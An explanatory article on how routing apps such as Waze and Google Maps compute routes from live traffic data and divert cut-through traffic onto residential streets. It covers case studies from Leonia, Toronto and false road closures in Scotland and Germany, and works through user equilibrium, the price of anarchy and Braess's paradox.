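# How routing apps reshaped traffic, and when advice followed by many people becomes control

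## What a routing app does and how it came to guide so many drivers

A routing app recommends a route to a driver and updates it using live traffic data. Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps are the best known. The driver enters a destination, the app proposes one or more routes with an arrival time for each, and a voice then gives turn-by-turn directions. The driver can ignore all of it, so a routing app is an advisory system, one that recommends actions to people but cannot carry them out.

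Since the 2010s, these recommendations have together helped push heavy traffic off main roads, onto residential streets and through small towns. Traffic engineers use the term "cut-through traffic" for vehicles that use local streets to get past a jam and have no business in the area. Residents have protested, and some municipalities have rebuilt their streets or, like Leonia in New Jersey, restricted them to people with a reason to be there. The shift came from a calculation that software runs for one driver at a time, without any planner designing the overall result. A reader can follow that calculation by hand.

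### The calculation

The software stores the road map as a graph, in which points represent junctions and arrows represent the stretches of road between them. A one-way street has one arrow, and a two-way street has two. Each arrow has a number called its weight. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) uses an app like Waze as a teaching case. In that case, the weight is the time a car needs to cross the stretch, and the task is to find the route from start to destination with the smallest total. Google keeps its own code private, so the textbook method illustrates the type of calculation but does not describe how Google Maps or Waze actually works.

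The classic method is Dijkstra's algorithm, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. For every junction v it keeps a number d(v), the shortest time found so far from the start. At the outset d is zero for the start and infinite everywhere else. The algorithm then repeatedly takes the junction u with the lowest time among those it has not yet dealt with, looks at each arrow leading out of u, and applies one rule:

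d(v) ← min{ d(v), d(u) + c(u,v) }

Here c(u,v) is the driving time from u to v. If a route through u reaches v faster than any found before, its time replaces the old one.

In an invented example, a driver can get home by motorway, in two stretches of 4 and 8 minutes, or by local streets, in three stretches of 5, 6 and 4 minutes. The motorway is faster, at 12 minutes to 15. Then a crash raises the second motorway stretch from 8 minutes to 20. The algorithm first finds the motorway route, which now takes 24 minutes, then works through the local junctions, finds a route home that takes 15, and replaces 24 with 15. The app recommends the local streets. It would do so even if the crash had raised that stretch to only 12 minutes and the detour saved one minute. Bellenguez and colleagues remark that the time saved by such detours is sometimes negligible.

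Because real maps are large, developers use several methods to speed up the search. A variant called A\* also estimates the remaining time from each junction, so that the search heads towards the destination instead of spreading in all directions. The software can also search from both ends at once until the two searches meet, and it can work out some routes in advance.

Traffic makes the problem harder, because the time a stretch takes depends on when the car gets there. Dijkstra's method relies on the first part of a quickest route being itself a quickest route, which is true when travel times are fixed but can fail when they change. In an example from Bellenguez and colleagues, a car can reach a junction at minute 1 directly or at minute 2 by a detour. The last stretch takes ten minutes if the car enters it at minute 1, but only one minute if it enters at minute 2. The driver would therefore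 arrive at minute 11 by the direct way and at minute 3 by the detour, but the algorithm would have discarded the detour at the junction. In its general form the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large map. Software can avoid this difficulty by assuming that a car that enters a stretch earlier also leaves it earlier. This is realistic on ordinary roads, where drivers do not usually arrive sooner by waiting. Dijkstra's method then works again, provided that the software uses the travel time for each stretch at the moment the car reaches it.

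The app estimates travel times using data from drivers' phones. A phone with the app open reports its location and speed, and the company combines the reports from all the phones on a stretch of road to estimate how fast traffic is moving there. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) presented this to the public as a small good deed that commuters could do while stuck in a jam. Around the same time, according to eWeek's *Google Maps Now Shows Live Traffic Reports for Back Roads*, Google extended its live traffic display to arterial roads, the main through streets of a town. Another passage of Google's post, reproduced on the website History of Information, explains that the method is useful only when a great many devices report their speeds. Having more users is therefore an advantage, because each new user improves the estimates for all the others, and better estimates attract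 more users.

At first the companies used the traces only as a record, to estimate how fast traffic usually moves on a road at a given hour. They added live information as the records grew and mobile networks improved, as the traffic researcher Jane Macfarlane (2019) recounts in *Your navigation app is making traffic unmanageable*. By 2026, Google Maps had more than 5 million traffic updates a second worldwide, plus more than 10 million reports a day from drivers about problems such as crashes and roadworks, according to Daniel (2026) in *How we’re reimagining Maps with Gemini*.

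Waze describes a similar arrangement on its help page. It collects data on every road that someone drives with the app open and uses those data the next time it compares possible routes. A driver who tries a back street therefore gives Waze data it can use to suggest that street to others.

The last step is rerouting. Conditions change during the trip, so the software repeats the search from the car's current position. It may advise a driver on the motorway to leave two exits before a crash, and give the same advice to many others approaching the same spot.

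### What the calculation leaves out

This procedure does not record what a street is for, so a crossing time of four minutes counts the same whether the street runs past warehouses or a primary school. According to Bellenguez and colleagues, it also leaves out noise and fumes for residents, danger in front of schools, queues that block the way to a hospital, and wear on road surfaces not built for such loads. A speed bump affects the result only by slowing cars down. To account for a town's priorities, they argue, the companies would have to work with local authorities and agree on a way to feed the authorities' decisions into the software alongside users' traces.

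Traffic engineers have long built those priorities into the roads by sorting them into a hierarchy. Motorways (freeways, in American usage) and other arterial roads carry long trips at speed, collector roads gather traffic from the neighbourhoods, and local streets give access to homes. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022) describes how direction signs maintain this order without compulsion. A driver who follows the signs starts on a local street, moves onto larger and larger roads, and returns to smaller ones only near the destination. Routing apps do not follow that pattern. In July 2022 Google Maps suggested a route through Fremont, California, that left an interstate, ran along two arterial roads and a collector, and then rejoined the same interstate.

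Cabannes also distinguishes two easily confused meanings of "capacity". A road's hourly traffic capacity is the density of vehicles it can take before it jams. Its daily planning capacity is the number of vehicles it is supposed to carry in a day before residents' quality of life, safety and the upkeep of the road begin to suffer. A quiet street can carry several times its planning capacity in a day without a queue forming. The time it takes to cross the street then hardly changes, so it still looks like a good shortcut, because travel time reflects jams but not the other problems caused by too much traffic.

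Macfarlane told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that she knew of no change inside the routing systems to spare such streets. Waze has since added a feature that takes account of the driver's taste, though not of the street. *Waze rolls out new customization features and more Gemini updates* (Berkovich, 2026) announced in July that the app would suggest routes in line with a driver's earlier trips, so that someone who prefers highways to local streets with many stops sees highways first. A driver who likes back streets would presumably see more of them.

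### How shortcuts stopped being secret

For most of the twentieth century, local streets needed little protection because few outsiders knew them well enough to use them. The journalist Laura Bliss, in *Shortcuts*, recalls how her father avoided the 405 freeway in Los Angeles by taking Woodcliff, Roscomare and Bellagio roads. He had worked out his detours over decades of commuting, with a worn street atlas in the car, and he taught them to his children when they began to drive. In the 1980s, the writer Brian Roberts published a book of Los Angeles shortcuts. But most drivers stayed on freeways and arterial roads. They were no less selfish then, but they were limited by how well they knew the roads, as Brasuell (2018) writes in *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help*.

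Planners relied on this when they estimated the traffic on a street from the number of people living around it, according to a passage by Macfarlane quoted in Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*. The estimate holds as long as most drivers on a street live there or are visiting. No law kept strangers off most such streets. They stayed away because they didn't know the routes, which took no effort to maintain.

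Earlier traffic information did little to change this arrangement. Cabannes traces it from the electronic message signs that appeared over American highways in the 1950s, through the first electronic route guidance of the late 1960s, to highway radio bulletins in 1975. Honda built a prototype car navigation unit in 1981. But for decades only a few highways had sensors, so there was little live information to pass on, and signs and bulletins gave every driver the same news, not a detour worked out for each car. In *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017) started their model of how apps spread traffic with no app use, which they took to represent the situation around 2005.

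A start-up in the suburbs of Tel Aviv launched Waze in 2009. Bliss writes that its stated aim was to save drivers five minutes on every trip. Volunteers corrected the map and flagged collisions, closures and speed traps, which gave Waze an edge over rivals that relied on passive data. Google bought the company in 2013, for about $1 billion according to Bliss and $1.3 billion according to Silicon UK's *Google’s Waze Qualifies For More Stringent EU Rules*. Google has since owned both Waze and Google Maps, the two apps that appear most often in complaints about cut-through traffic. Ride-hailing further increased the use of routing software, since Uber and Lyft drivers follow it for much of their working day.

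### How many drivers follow the advice

Google Maps has more than 2 billion users worldwide, according to *Google overhauls its Maps app, adding in more AI features* (San Mateo Daily Journal, March 2026). Waze says it has about 180 million users a month, twice the 90 million that Bliss reported around the app's tenth birthday.

European law has made Google publish more detailed user numbers. *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) puts Waze at 50.5 million monthly users in the European Union for the second half of 2024. Google reported 40.5 million for early 2023 but has since changed how it counts. For Google Maps, the newer filing gives 289.9 million signed-in accounts, in a union of about 449 million people. Google warns that a person with several accounts is counted several times. The Maps figure covers only the parts of the service that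 show material contributed by users, and it includes people who weren't driving, such as someone who looked up a restaurant and walked there. Waze was still above 45 million users, the level at which stricter EU rules can apply, when Tar (2026) reported in *Waze might be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* that the European Commission was discussing a possible designation. Google maintains that Waze is not an online platform as the law defines the term.

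American figures have the same weakness, since they include people who use the apps only occasionally. Bliss cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which 90 percent of smartphone owners got driving directions from their phones at least some of the time. The market researcher EMARKETER (2026) counts anyone who opens a map app once a month as a user.

A town would need two other figures: adoption, the share of drivers in its area who use a routing app, and compliance, the share of recommendations that users follow. No public figure exists for either. Bliss writes that officials and academics have no means of measuring how many app-reliant drivers pass through a street, which is more credible than the claim earlier in the same essay that virtually everyone on the road is following an app. Cabannes explains that a detector in the road surface counts the cars that cross it but does not record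 where they came from or where they are going, and only a car's full path shows whether it was cutting through. The app companies hold many such paths, but cities mostly do not.

Even a good figure for compliance would be a poor measure of an app's effect on traffic. Many drivers run the app on a commute they know by heart and would have taken the recommended route anyway. But even a small share of drivers changing route can matter. Suppose 5,000 cars an hour approach a jam on a motorway and 4 percent of them turn off because of the app. Traffic on the motorway barely changes, but the street at the bottom of the ramp gets 200 extra cars an hour, more than three a minute, driven by people who have never been there before.

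There is also some evidence that apps don't always recommend the quickest route. The anthropologist Alex Rosenblat, whose book *Uberland* is cited by Bliss, found that apps occasionally send people on longer or slower routes, without telling them, to gather data about the roads. It is unclear how often this happens, and it may be rare, but it means a company can sometimes recommend a slower route and still have people drive it.

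Every one of those drivers could have stayed on the motorway. The app only gave them advice and had no way to enforce it. Can a system like that still come to control what happens?

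## The streets and towns that received the diverted traffic

### Leonia, New Jersey

Leonia is a borough of about 9,200 people, two miles or so from the George Washington Bridge into New York. More than 140,000 vehicles cross the bridge each day, most of them in commuting hours, and nearby Interstate 95 has three exits for the town. Police chief Thomas Rowe, who had a force of 18, cited studies in which more than 2,000 vehicles often came through Leonia from just one of those exits, according to Butler Eagle's *Town beset by high traffic from apps closes off streets*. The article does not give the period of the count, so the figure could refer to one rush hour or a whole day.

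The mayor, Judah Zeigler, gave larger numbers in an NPR interview, which appears in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare*. He said that about 4,000 cars used to enter Leonia in the morning and evening rush hours, and that the number rose to 12,000 when there was a tie-up at the bridge. His words compare an ordinary day with a bad day at the bridge, not traffic before and after the apps, but the article presents the increase as a tripling that happened almost overnight as apps spread. A jam at the bridge would presumably have sent more drivers through Leonia before the apps existed, too.

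The 4,000 cars the mayor cited are less than 3 percent of the bridge's daily traffic, and the 12,000 are less than 9 percent. But 12,000 cars is more than one for every resident of the town.

Leonia was also a shortcut before anyone had a routing app. CBS News' *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps* recounts that for years, commuters who knew the area left the motorway when the bridge backed up and cut through the town. They mostly used the main road. Later, more drivers seem to have known a way through and to have taken different streets. Zeigler described drivers turning right, left, right and left again through narrow side streets to save three minutes. One resident, Melissa Soesman, told CBS News that it sometimes took her 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway. The zigzag routes are better evidence against the apps than the mayor's totals, because a stranger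 would be unlikely to find such a route without directions.

In January 2018 the borough closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at commuting times, and Waze changed its map to match. The Butler Eagle reported that a resident who noticed fewer cars on the first day wondered whether people were just worried about tickets. Drivers faced a possible $200 fine from the same time that the app stopped suggesting the side streets, so no one could tell from a fall in traffic which of the two had kept them away.

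### Toronto's Eglinton Avenue West and Allen Road

Toronto has published much more data than Leonia, and in that data the apps' role looks more complicated. Allen Road is an expressway that ends at Eglinton Avenue West, an ordinary main street. It was meant to continue downtown as part of the Spadina Expressway, but the city dropped that project in the early 1970s after heavy public criticism (blogTO, 2026). Commuters heading north therefore have to crowd onto the expressway from Eglinton.

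Construction of a light-rail line kept some lanes at the junction closed from 2014 to early 2023. According to City of Toronto's *Redesign Study of the Intersection of Eglinton Avenue West* (2025), one lane turning left and two turning right could enter the expressway ramp at the same time before the works. When the junction reopened in May 2023, two lanes from each side took turns, and there was a new pedestrian crossing. The designers had assumed that most people on foot would use the entrances of a new station, but those stayed shut until November 2025. Until then, people pressed the pedestrian button at the ramp 94 percent of the time on weekday afternoons, according to City of Toronto's *Redesign Study of the Intersection of Eglinton Avenue West* (2026).

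In February 2025 the city council adopted a motion by councillor Mike Colle about the junction. In *Study of Redesign Options to Address the High Level of Congestion*, Colle complained of "unprecedented traffic infiltration" on residential streets as thousands of commuters looked for shortcuts or followed directions from Waze and Google Maps. He also blamed more than a decade of construction and an expressway that empties into the middle of the city. Colle gave no traffic count to support the word "unprecedented", but the phrase has since been used as evidence against the apps.

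In the City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report to Redesign Study of the Intersection of Eglinton Avenue West* (2025), staff traced the congestion mainly to the junction's lack of capacity since 2023, which had turned neighbourhood streets into shortcuts to Allen Road. But at a public meeting in March 2026, recorded in the City's *Eglinton & Allen Intersection Study* (2026), staff said they had changed the traffic rules partly to stop GPS apps from sending drivers onto streets not designed for such volumes.

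The same record gives reason not to blame the apps alone. By 2007, before Waze existed, the city had banned left turns at Winona Drive and Eglinton to keep Allen Road traffic off neighbourhood streets. Josh Matlow, the councillor who seconded Colle's motion, later described a temporary cause. In *Bathurst and Eglinton Intersection Update*, he wrote that many commuters were using GPS navigation to cut through the Cedarvale neighbourhood, in part because the builders of the light-rail line had banned a left turn at a major junction nearby.

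In late 2025, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., 2,002 cars turned right from Eglinton into Old Forest Hill Road, and another 1,407 crossed Eglinton to continue along Old Forest Hill Road. In December the city introduced or extended turn bans at eight junctions. By mid-January, the local and collector roads that join Eglinton in the area carried 4,114 fewer cars in those twelve hours, while traffic on Eglinton rose.

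The 4,114 cars cannot all be attributed to the apps, because the bans applied equally to drivers following Google Maps, commuters who had found the shortcut years earlier and residents on their way home. The timing of the counts also complicates the comparison. Staff took most of the earlier counts in October or December and the later ones on two days in January. The station entrances opened in between, on 17 November, and people then pressed the button at the ramp 77 percent of the time in the afternoon, down from 94 percent. If the ramp then let more cars through, some drivers would have had less reason to leave Eglinton even without the bans.

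A change to the turn ban on Westover Hill Road came closer to isolating the effect of the apps. Matlow (2024) told his fellow councillors in *Westover Hill Road* that the apps did not register the street's long-standing rush-hour ban on left turns into Eglinton. Staff advised him that the apps would register a ban running from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. every day. The city made the change in October 2024, and staff later reported less traffic on the street, though some of it had moved to other streets nearby. Because the turn was already illegal at rush hour, a fall in rush-hour traffic would have pointed to the apps if police checks had stayed the same, but staff did not give figures by hour.

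Westover Hill Road also shows that a low traffic count can hide congestion. Matlow wrote that relatively few cars used the road. But there was no traffic light at the end, so drivers could not get out onto Eglinton, and the queue made the street almost impassable.

Residents' impressions can mislead too. At the March meeting, one person complained of heavy traffic on Markdale Avenue, but staff had found that volumes there were within the street's expected capacity. Another described a new jam near Spadina Road that blocked a driveway, but staff had found no increase there, either in their counts or when they visited. Either the counts missed the worst moments or the residents were generalising from a few bad days.

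### Places without a useful count

Most of the other well-known cases rest on impressions of this kind. *Whatever happened to getting lost?* (Datta, 2026) recalls that by 2017 Fremont, California, had restricted turns at commuting times on its busiest residential shortcuts and shared the restrictions with Waze. Officials evidently thought the problem was serious enough to inconvenience their own residents. That is a reason to take the complaint seriously, but it doesn't show how many cars the apps added.

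A Los Angeles city council member urged the city to take legal action against Waze over safety, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media. The complaint did not include figures. Several of the city's hillside streets were shortcuts long before the complaint, including those that Laura Bliss's father taught his children. Residents of a Tel Aviv suburb near where Waze began have made a similar complaint. In Montreal, residents of one street nicknamed it "the highway" in 2019 and suspected Waze and Google Maps of sending traffic there, Datta writes.

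Elsewhere in Toronto, Waze and Google Maps directed traffic, including trucks, onto Donlea Drive and other local roads, where it blocked driveways and held up emergency vehicles, according to a document published by the City. Donlea Drive runs parallel to a stretch of Eglinton Avenue East that has long queues almost every workday, so any driver stuck there could have worked out without an app that a parallel street might be faster.

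The residents may still be right. People who have lived on a street for twenty years notice when it changes, and a routing app's calculations would produce exactly the traffic they describe. But residents can usually see only how many cars pass, not why each driver came.

### How much of the traffic the apps caused

A before-and-after count can show how much traffic rose on a street, and at what hours. If it records turns, it can also show whether the cars were heading for the motorway. It cannot separate the effect of the apps from that of other changes in the same period, such as a new junction layout, roadworks or general growth in traffic.

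Growth in traffic is hard to allow for. Suppose a main road can carry 4,000 cars an hour and 4,000 drivers want to use it. There is no queue, so nobody has a reason to leave. If demand then grows by 5 percent, 200 more cars arrive every hour than the road can carry. Without routing apps, 40 drivers might know a way through the side streets while the rest wait. With the apps, 200 might take the side streets.

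The residents now see 200 extra cars an hour and want to know how many the apps caused. Without the apps, 160 of them (80 percent) would disappear. Without the growth in demand, all 200 would. The two shares add up to 180 percent because most of the cars are there only when both causes are present. A city engineer who blames the junction and a resident who blames Waze can therefore both be right about the same car. General congestion can also be a cause on a street where traffic has tripled, even if demand grew by only 5 percent.

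It is better to ask how many cars would have come with the same jam but no apps. A researcher could estimate this by comparing similar streets in places where more and fewer drivers use apps, or by using the app companies' records of individual cars' full routes.

Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues describe the research on how routing apps affect traffic as "fragmented and contradictory" in *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*. They cite Leonia and an episode in the Italian mountains in October 2024, when drivers who followed Google Maps to get past motorway queues got stuck in local villages. But in their simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, the apps' recommendations shifted traffic towards motorways and main roads, the opposite of what residents complain about.

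The two findings need not conflict. The simulations used routes that the services recommend in typical traffic, when a main road is often fastest, and left out live rerouting around unexpected jams. An app could easily keep drivers on the main road on most days and send them through a village on the days with the worst jams, which residents would remember.

### When the map is wrong

Falsely reported closures allow a cleaner test of the app's influence, because the road stays open and can carry as many cars as before. If drivers leave it anyway, they are reacting to the app or to other drivers who are reacting to the app.

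In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed when it was open. The app recommended a single-lane road through the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig, and two-way traffic quickly overwhelmed that road. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026), which draws on BBC reporting, reports that some drivers had to reverse to get out and others sped past people's homes. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) adds that the trouble lasted a whole weekend and that some residents could not leave home. Google says it has fixed the error, though people still reported traffic problems days later.

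A larger error occurred in Germany on 29 May 2025, at the start of a four-day holiday break. Google Maps showed motorways across the country as closed, many of them near cities such as Berlin, Düsseldorf and Dortmund. Drivers looked for other routes and caused jams on them, according to Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country*, which relays a report in The Guardian. TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* points out that Apple Maps showed the same roads moving freely, as did Waze, which Google also owns. Heavy holiday traffic would probably have caused some jams that day anyway, so the effect of the error is harder to judge than in Perthshire.

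For more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3 motorway as closed near Wiesbaden, a city close to Frankfurt. Many drivers left the motorway and tried to continue through Wiesbaden, with the worst effects at rush hour, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Andreas Kowol, who heads the city's transport department, demanded that Google correct such errors within minutes.

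Apparent app errors have also diverted traffic on a smaller scale. On the Brenner motorway in northern Italy, Google Maps twice reported problems or closures that the road's operator could not confirm. 9colonne's *Phantom closure on the Brenner highway* reports that the earlier error lasted a whole day and sent many drivers into the town of Sterzing. Toronto staff attributed a short burst of extra traffic on Camberwell Road, near Allen Road, to a Google Maps glitch. Datta writes that another glitch sent drivers the wrong way up a one-way street in the city in May 2026, and that officials put up a temporary "Do Not Enter" sign.

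These episodes are the best evidence that an app's advice can by itself put enough cars on a small road to block it. They are weaker evidence of how many drivers follow the advice, because none of these accounts gives a vehicle count and it does not take many cars to jam a single-lane road, where two cars that meet may be unable to pass until one reverses. In Perthshire, a small share of the A9's traffic could have been enough.

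An error of this kind is also a poor guide to how drivers respond to routing advice on an ordinary day. Drivers who believe the road ahead is closed have little choice but to leave it, so they are presumably more likely to follow the advice than drivers who could save two minutes. Roads wrongly marked as closed make the news when chaos follows, so the known cases probably exaggerate the usual effect of such errors.

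No one at Google chose to send cars through Guay. The errors show that the app can move traffic, but they don't show that Google could use it to bring about a particular result on purpose.

### The companies' case

Waze applauded Leonia's restrictions in a statement that Buffalo Toronto Public Media printed. It added that spreading congestion across public roads, "big and small", was a universal problem that existed long before GPS apps.

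There is a good argument behind that statement. A residential street is usually a public road, and the people who live on it have no more right to drive there than anyone else. They also drive through other people's neighbourhoods, as a Leonia resident does when commuting to Manhattan. For decades only people who knew the area could use the best shortcuts, and the apps opened them to everyone, including nurses and delivery drivers who cannot choose when they travel. Every car that leaves a jammed main road also shortens the queue for those who stay, including bus passengers and ambulance crews. On this view the apps use road space that would otherwise stand empty, and the real problem is the lack of capacity on the main road. Toronto's engineers said much the same about their own junction.

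Google has some evidence of a general benefit. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Google Maps in Salt Lake City that found average cuts of 6.5 percent in travel time and 1.7 percent in carbon dioxide emissions, though they note that nobody outside the company can replicate it. A citywide average also doesn't show what happened on any particular street, and a town like Leonia could be worse off even if the region benefited.

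The public-roads argument works best when the side street leads all the way around the jam. If a crash blocks a motorway and the local road rejoins it beyond the crash, drivers who take the detour bypass the blocked stretch, and everyone behind them gains. The argument is then hard to answer on traffic grounds alone, although noise and danger on the local road still count against it.

Leonia is different, because a commuter who cuts through the town still has to cross the George Washington Bridge. If the bridge is the bottleneck, the detour does not increase the number of cars that reach New York each hour. It moves part of the queue onto residential streets, and drivers who take it get ahead of those who stayed on the motorway, who then wait longer.

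In Toronto, the detour may even have slowed the main road. Cars that had left or avoided Eglinton had to merge back in near the Allen Road ramp, where space was tightest. Matlow wrote in 2024 that traffic on Westover Hill Road was worsening congestion on the approach to the ramp. Staff gave the same reason for acting on that street before the rest of their plan was ready, saying that cars from side streets north and south of Eglinton were trying to merge at the same spot.

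## Why the best route for each driver can be bad for everyone else

A detour around a jam can shorten the average trip and still leave a town worse off. In other places, a new route slows every driver down, even though each takes the fastest route available. Traffic researchers had studied both problems for decades before routing apps existed. An example with just two roads can show the arithmetic.

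### Two roads and 4,000 drivers

Suppose 4,000 drivers make the same trip in one rush hour. They can use a motorway or a shorter, narrower street through a town. If x cars take the motorway and y take the street, the trip in minutes is:

motorway: 20 + x/200

town street: 15 + y/50

Each extra car slows the street four times as much as it would slow the motorway. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that each extra car on a road adds the same delay, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Real roads tend to keep their speed until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply.

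Before routing apps, only 200 drivers know about the street. They get through in 19 minutes while the other 3,800 spend 39 minutes on the motorway, so the average trip is 38 minutes.

Then everyone gets an app. The street is 20 minutes faster, so the app sends drivers there, and each of them slows the street a little and speeds up the motorway a little. This continues until both roads take 35 minutes, with 3,000 cars on the motorway and 1,000 on the street. Nobody can then save time by switching.

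Traffic researchers usually define a user equilibrium as a state in which every route that drivers use takes the same time and a single car would be no faster on any unused route. The definition goes back to Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952). The equilibrium holds only if all drivers choose their routes by travel time, an assumption that IMA's *Network Models of Route Choice* describes as a simplification. Routing apps make this assumption more realistic because they compare travel times for drivers who could not have done so themselves. In a simulation by Keimer and colleagues, travel times converged to a single value as the share of drivers with an app grew.

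The app has saved the average driver three minutes. The 3,800 people who did not know the street save four minutes each, whether they switch to it or stay on the motorway, but the 200 who already knew it lose 16 minutes each.

### What the drivers could still save

Total travel time can be higher than necessary even when both routes take equally long. At the equilibrium, one more car on the street delays 1,000 cars by 1.2 seconds each, or 20 minutes in total. One more car on the motorway delays 3,000 cars by 0.3 seconds each, or 15 minutes in total. A driver who switched from the street to the motorway would therefore arrive at practically the same time and save the other drivers about five minutes between them. But no driver has a reason to switch, because the app compares only that driver's own travel times.

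The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers together. Here the total is

x(20 + x/200) + y(15 + y/50)

and it is lowest when one more car would add the same amount on either road, counting both its own trip and the delay to others:

20 + x/100 = 15 + y/25

With 4,000 cars, that puts 3,100 on the motorway and 900 on the street, barely different from the equilibrium. The average trip would be less than four seconds shorter, and 3,100 drivers would have to accept 35.5 minutes on the motorway when the street takes 33.

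The price of anarchy measures how much drivers lose by each choosing for themselves:

price of anarchy = total travel time at the user equilibrium ÷ total travel time at the system optimum

In the example the ratio is 140,000 ÷ 139,750, or about 1.002, but it can be much higher. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) gives a simpler example with two roads. A short bridge takes as many minutes as there are travellers on it, and a long freeway always takes ten. If ten travellers all choose the bridge, they need ten minutes each, or 100 in total. If five of them took the freeway instead, they would still need ten minutes each, but the five on the bridge would need only five minutes each, and the total would be 75. The ratio is therefore 100 ÷ 75, or 4/3, which is the highest possible on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.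 It can be higher when times rise more steeply.

Youn and colleagues also estimated the ratio for real street maps. Their model of Boston had 246 stretches of main road and 88 junctions, with travel times that hardly rose until a road neared capacity, then climbed steeply. Every car in the model drove from Harvard Square to Boston Common. At 10,000 vehicles an hour, travel time was about 30 percent higher at the equilibrium than at the optimum. For single trips across London and New York, the highest figures were 24 and 28 percent.

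These figures are for the worst traffic volume on each trip, in a city where everyone is going to the same place, so they don't mean that better coordination would save Boston drivers 30 percent on an ordinary day. In a range of artificial networks, the researchers found that the ratio was highest at intermediate traffic volumes. It was close to 1 in light traffic, because cars hardly delay one another, and in very heavy traffic, because the equilibrium and the optimum spread cars over the roads in nearly the same way.

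### The cost to residents

An externality is a harm that a choice imposes on people who had no part in it, such as the delay that a car causes other drivers. On a road with f cars, where each extra car adds t′(f) minutes to a trip, that delay is f × t′(f), which gives the 20 and 15 minutes above. A car also brings noise, fumes and danger to a street, and these affect people who may not be driving. Neither the user equilibrium nor the system optimum includes the noise, fumes or danger.

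To include them, someone has to put a number on them. Suppose each car that passes the houses does as much harm to residents as ten minutes of lost time. The condition for the best split becomes:

20 + x/100 = 15 + y/25 + 10

The solution is 3,300 cars on the motorway and 700 on the street. The table compares this split with the others, with all times in minutes.

| Split | Motorway cars | Street cars | Average trip | Drivers' total | Residents' cost | Sum |
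|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 200 know the street | 3,800 | 200 | 38.0 | 152,000 | 2,000 | 154,000 |
| User equilibrium, with the app | 3,000 | 1,000 | 35.0 | 140,000 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| System optimum for drivers | 3,100 | 900 | 34.9 | 139,750 | 9,000 | 148,750 |
| Best split with residents counted | 3,300 | 700 | 35.2 | 140,750 | 7,000 | 147,750 |

The app has put five times as many cars on the street, and the residents are right that they are worse off. But the drivers have gained 12,000 minutes and the residents have lost only 8,000, so on these numbers the app has done more good than harm. This result depends on the assumption that residents lose ten minutes per car. If they lost more than 15, the app would have done more harm than good. For the old 200 cars to be the best number, they would have to lose 35 minutes per car.

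The example supports the residents' complaint, but not everything they might ask for, because some extra traffic on the street is worth having unless the harm per car is very large. The harm per car is also unlikely to stay the same as traffic grows. A hundred extra cars may be a nuisance, while the next hundred create a queue that traps people in their driveways.

The app also spreads the gains and losses unevenly, which the totals don't show. If the street has 100 households, each loses the equivalent of 80 minutes every rush hour so that 3,800 drivers can save four minutes each. Someone who cares about fairness could reasonably object to that even though the total has improved.

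Economists' standard remedy is to charge drivers for the harm their trips do to others. At the split of 3,300 and 700, the charge would be worth 16.5 minutes on the motorway and 24 on the street, including ten for the harm to residents. Travel time plus the charge would then equal 53 minutes on each road, so drivers who considered only themselves would arrive at the best split. Youn and colleagues warn that such charges may leave drivers no better off if the government keeps the money.

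### Braess's paradox

On the two roads, the drivers as a group gained and the residents lost. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a different problem, in which the drivers themselves lose.

The best-known version comes from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*, a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2012). Rathour (2021) reproduces its road map in *Braess's Paradox*. Again, 4,000 drivers want to get from A to B. They can take a northern or a southern route, each with one narrow stretch and one wide one. A narrow stretch with n cars takes n/100 minutes, and a wide stretch always takes 45. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. The drivers split evenly, so 2,000 take each route and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

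Then a link opens between the midpoints of the two routes. It is so short that crossing it takes no time, and drivers can now take the narrow stretch in the north followed by the narrow stretch in the south. A narrow stretch takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, while a wide one takes 45. So every driver takes both narrow stretches, and every trip now takes 80 minutes.

HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* calculates that a driver who went back to an old route would take longer, with 40 minutes on a narrow stretch and 45 on a wide one, or 85 in total. Each driver is therefore better off using the link, even though all 4,000 would be better off if nobody used it.

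If only 500 drivers used the link and the other 3,500 split between the old routes, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. But nothing stops those 3,500 drivers from using it too.

A routing app can add a link to a driver's network without anyone building a road, simply by recommending a side street the driver didn't know about. When drivers learn of more routes, their total travel time can rise. Earlier researchers named this effect the Informational Braess' Paradox, as Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) recount in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*. The increase can be greatest when every driver knows every route.

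Closing a street appears to speed up traffic in some real cities, but only for a few streets. Youn and colleagues closed each of the 246 stretches in their Boston model in turn, recalculated the equilibrium, and found that travel times fell in six cases. The same was true of seven of 217 stretches in London and twelve of 319 in New York, though a different start or destination could change which ones. Closing nearly all the others slowed drivers down or made no difference. A town that closes a shortcut should therefore not expect drivers to benefit as well, although it may still have good reasons to close it.

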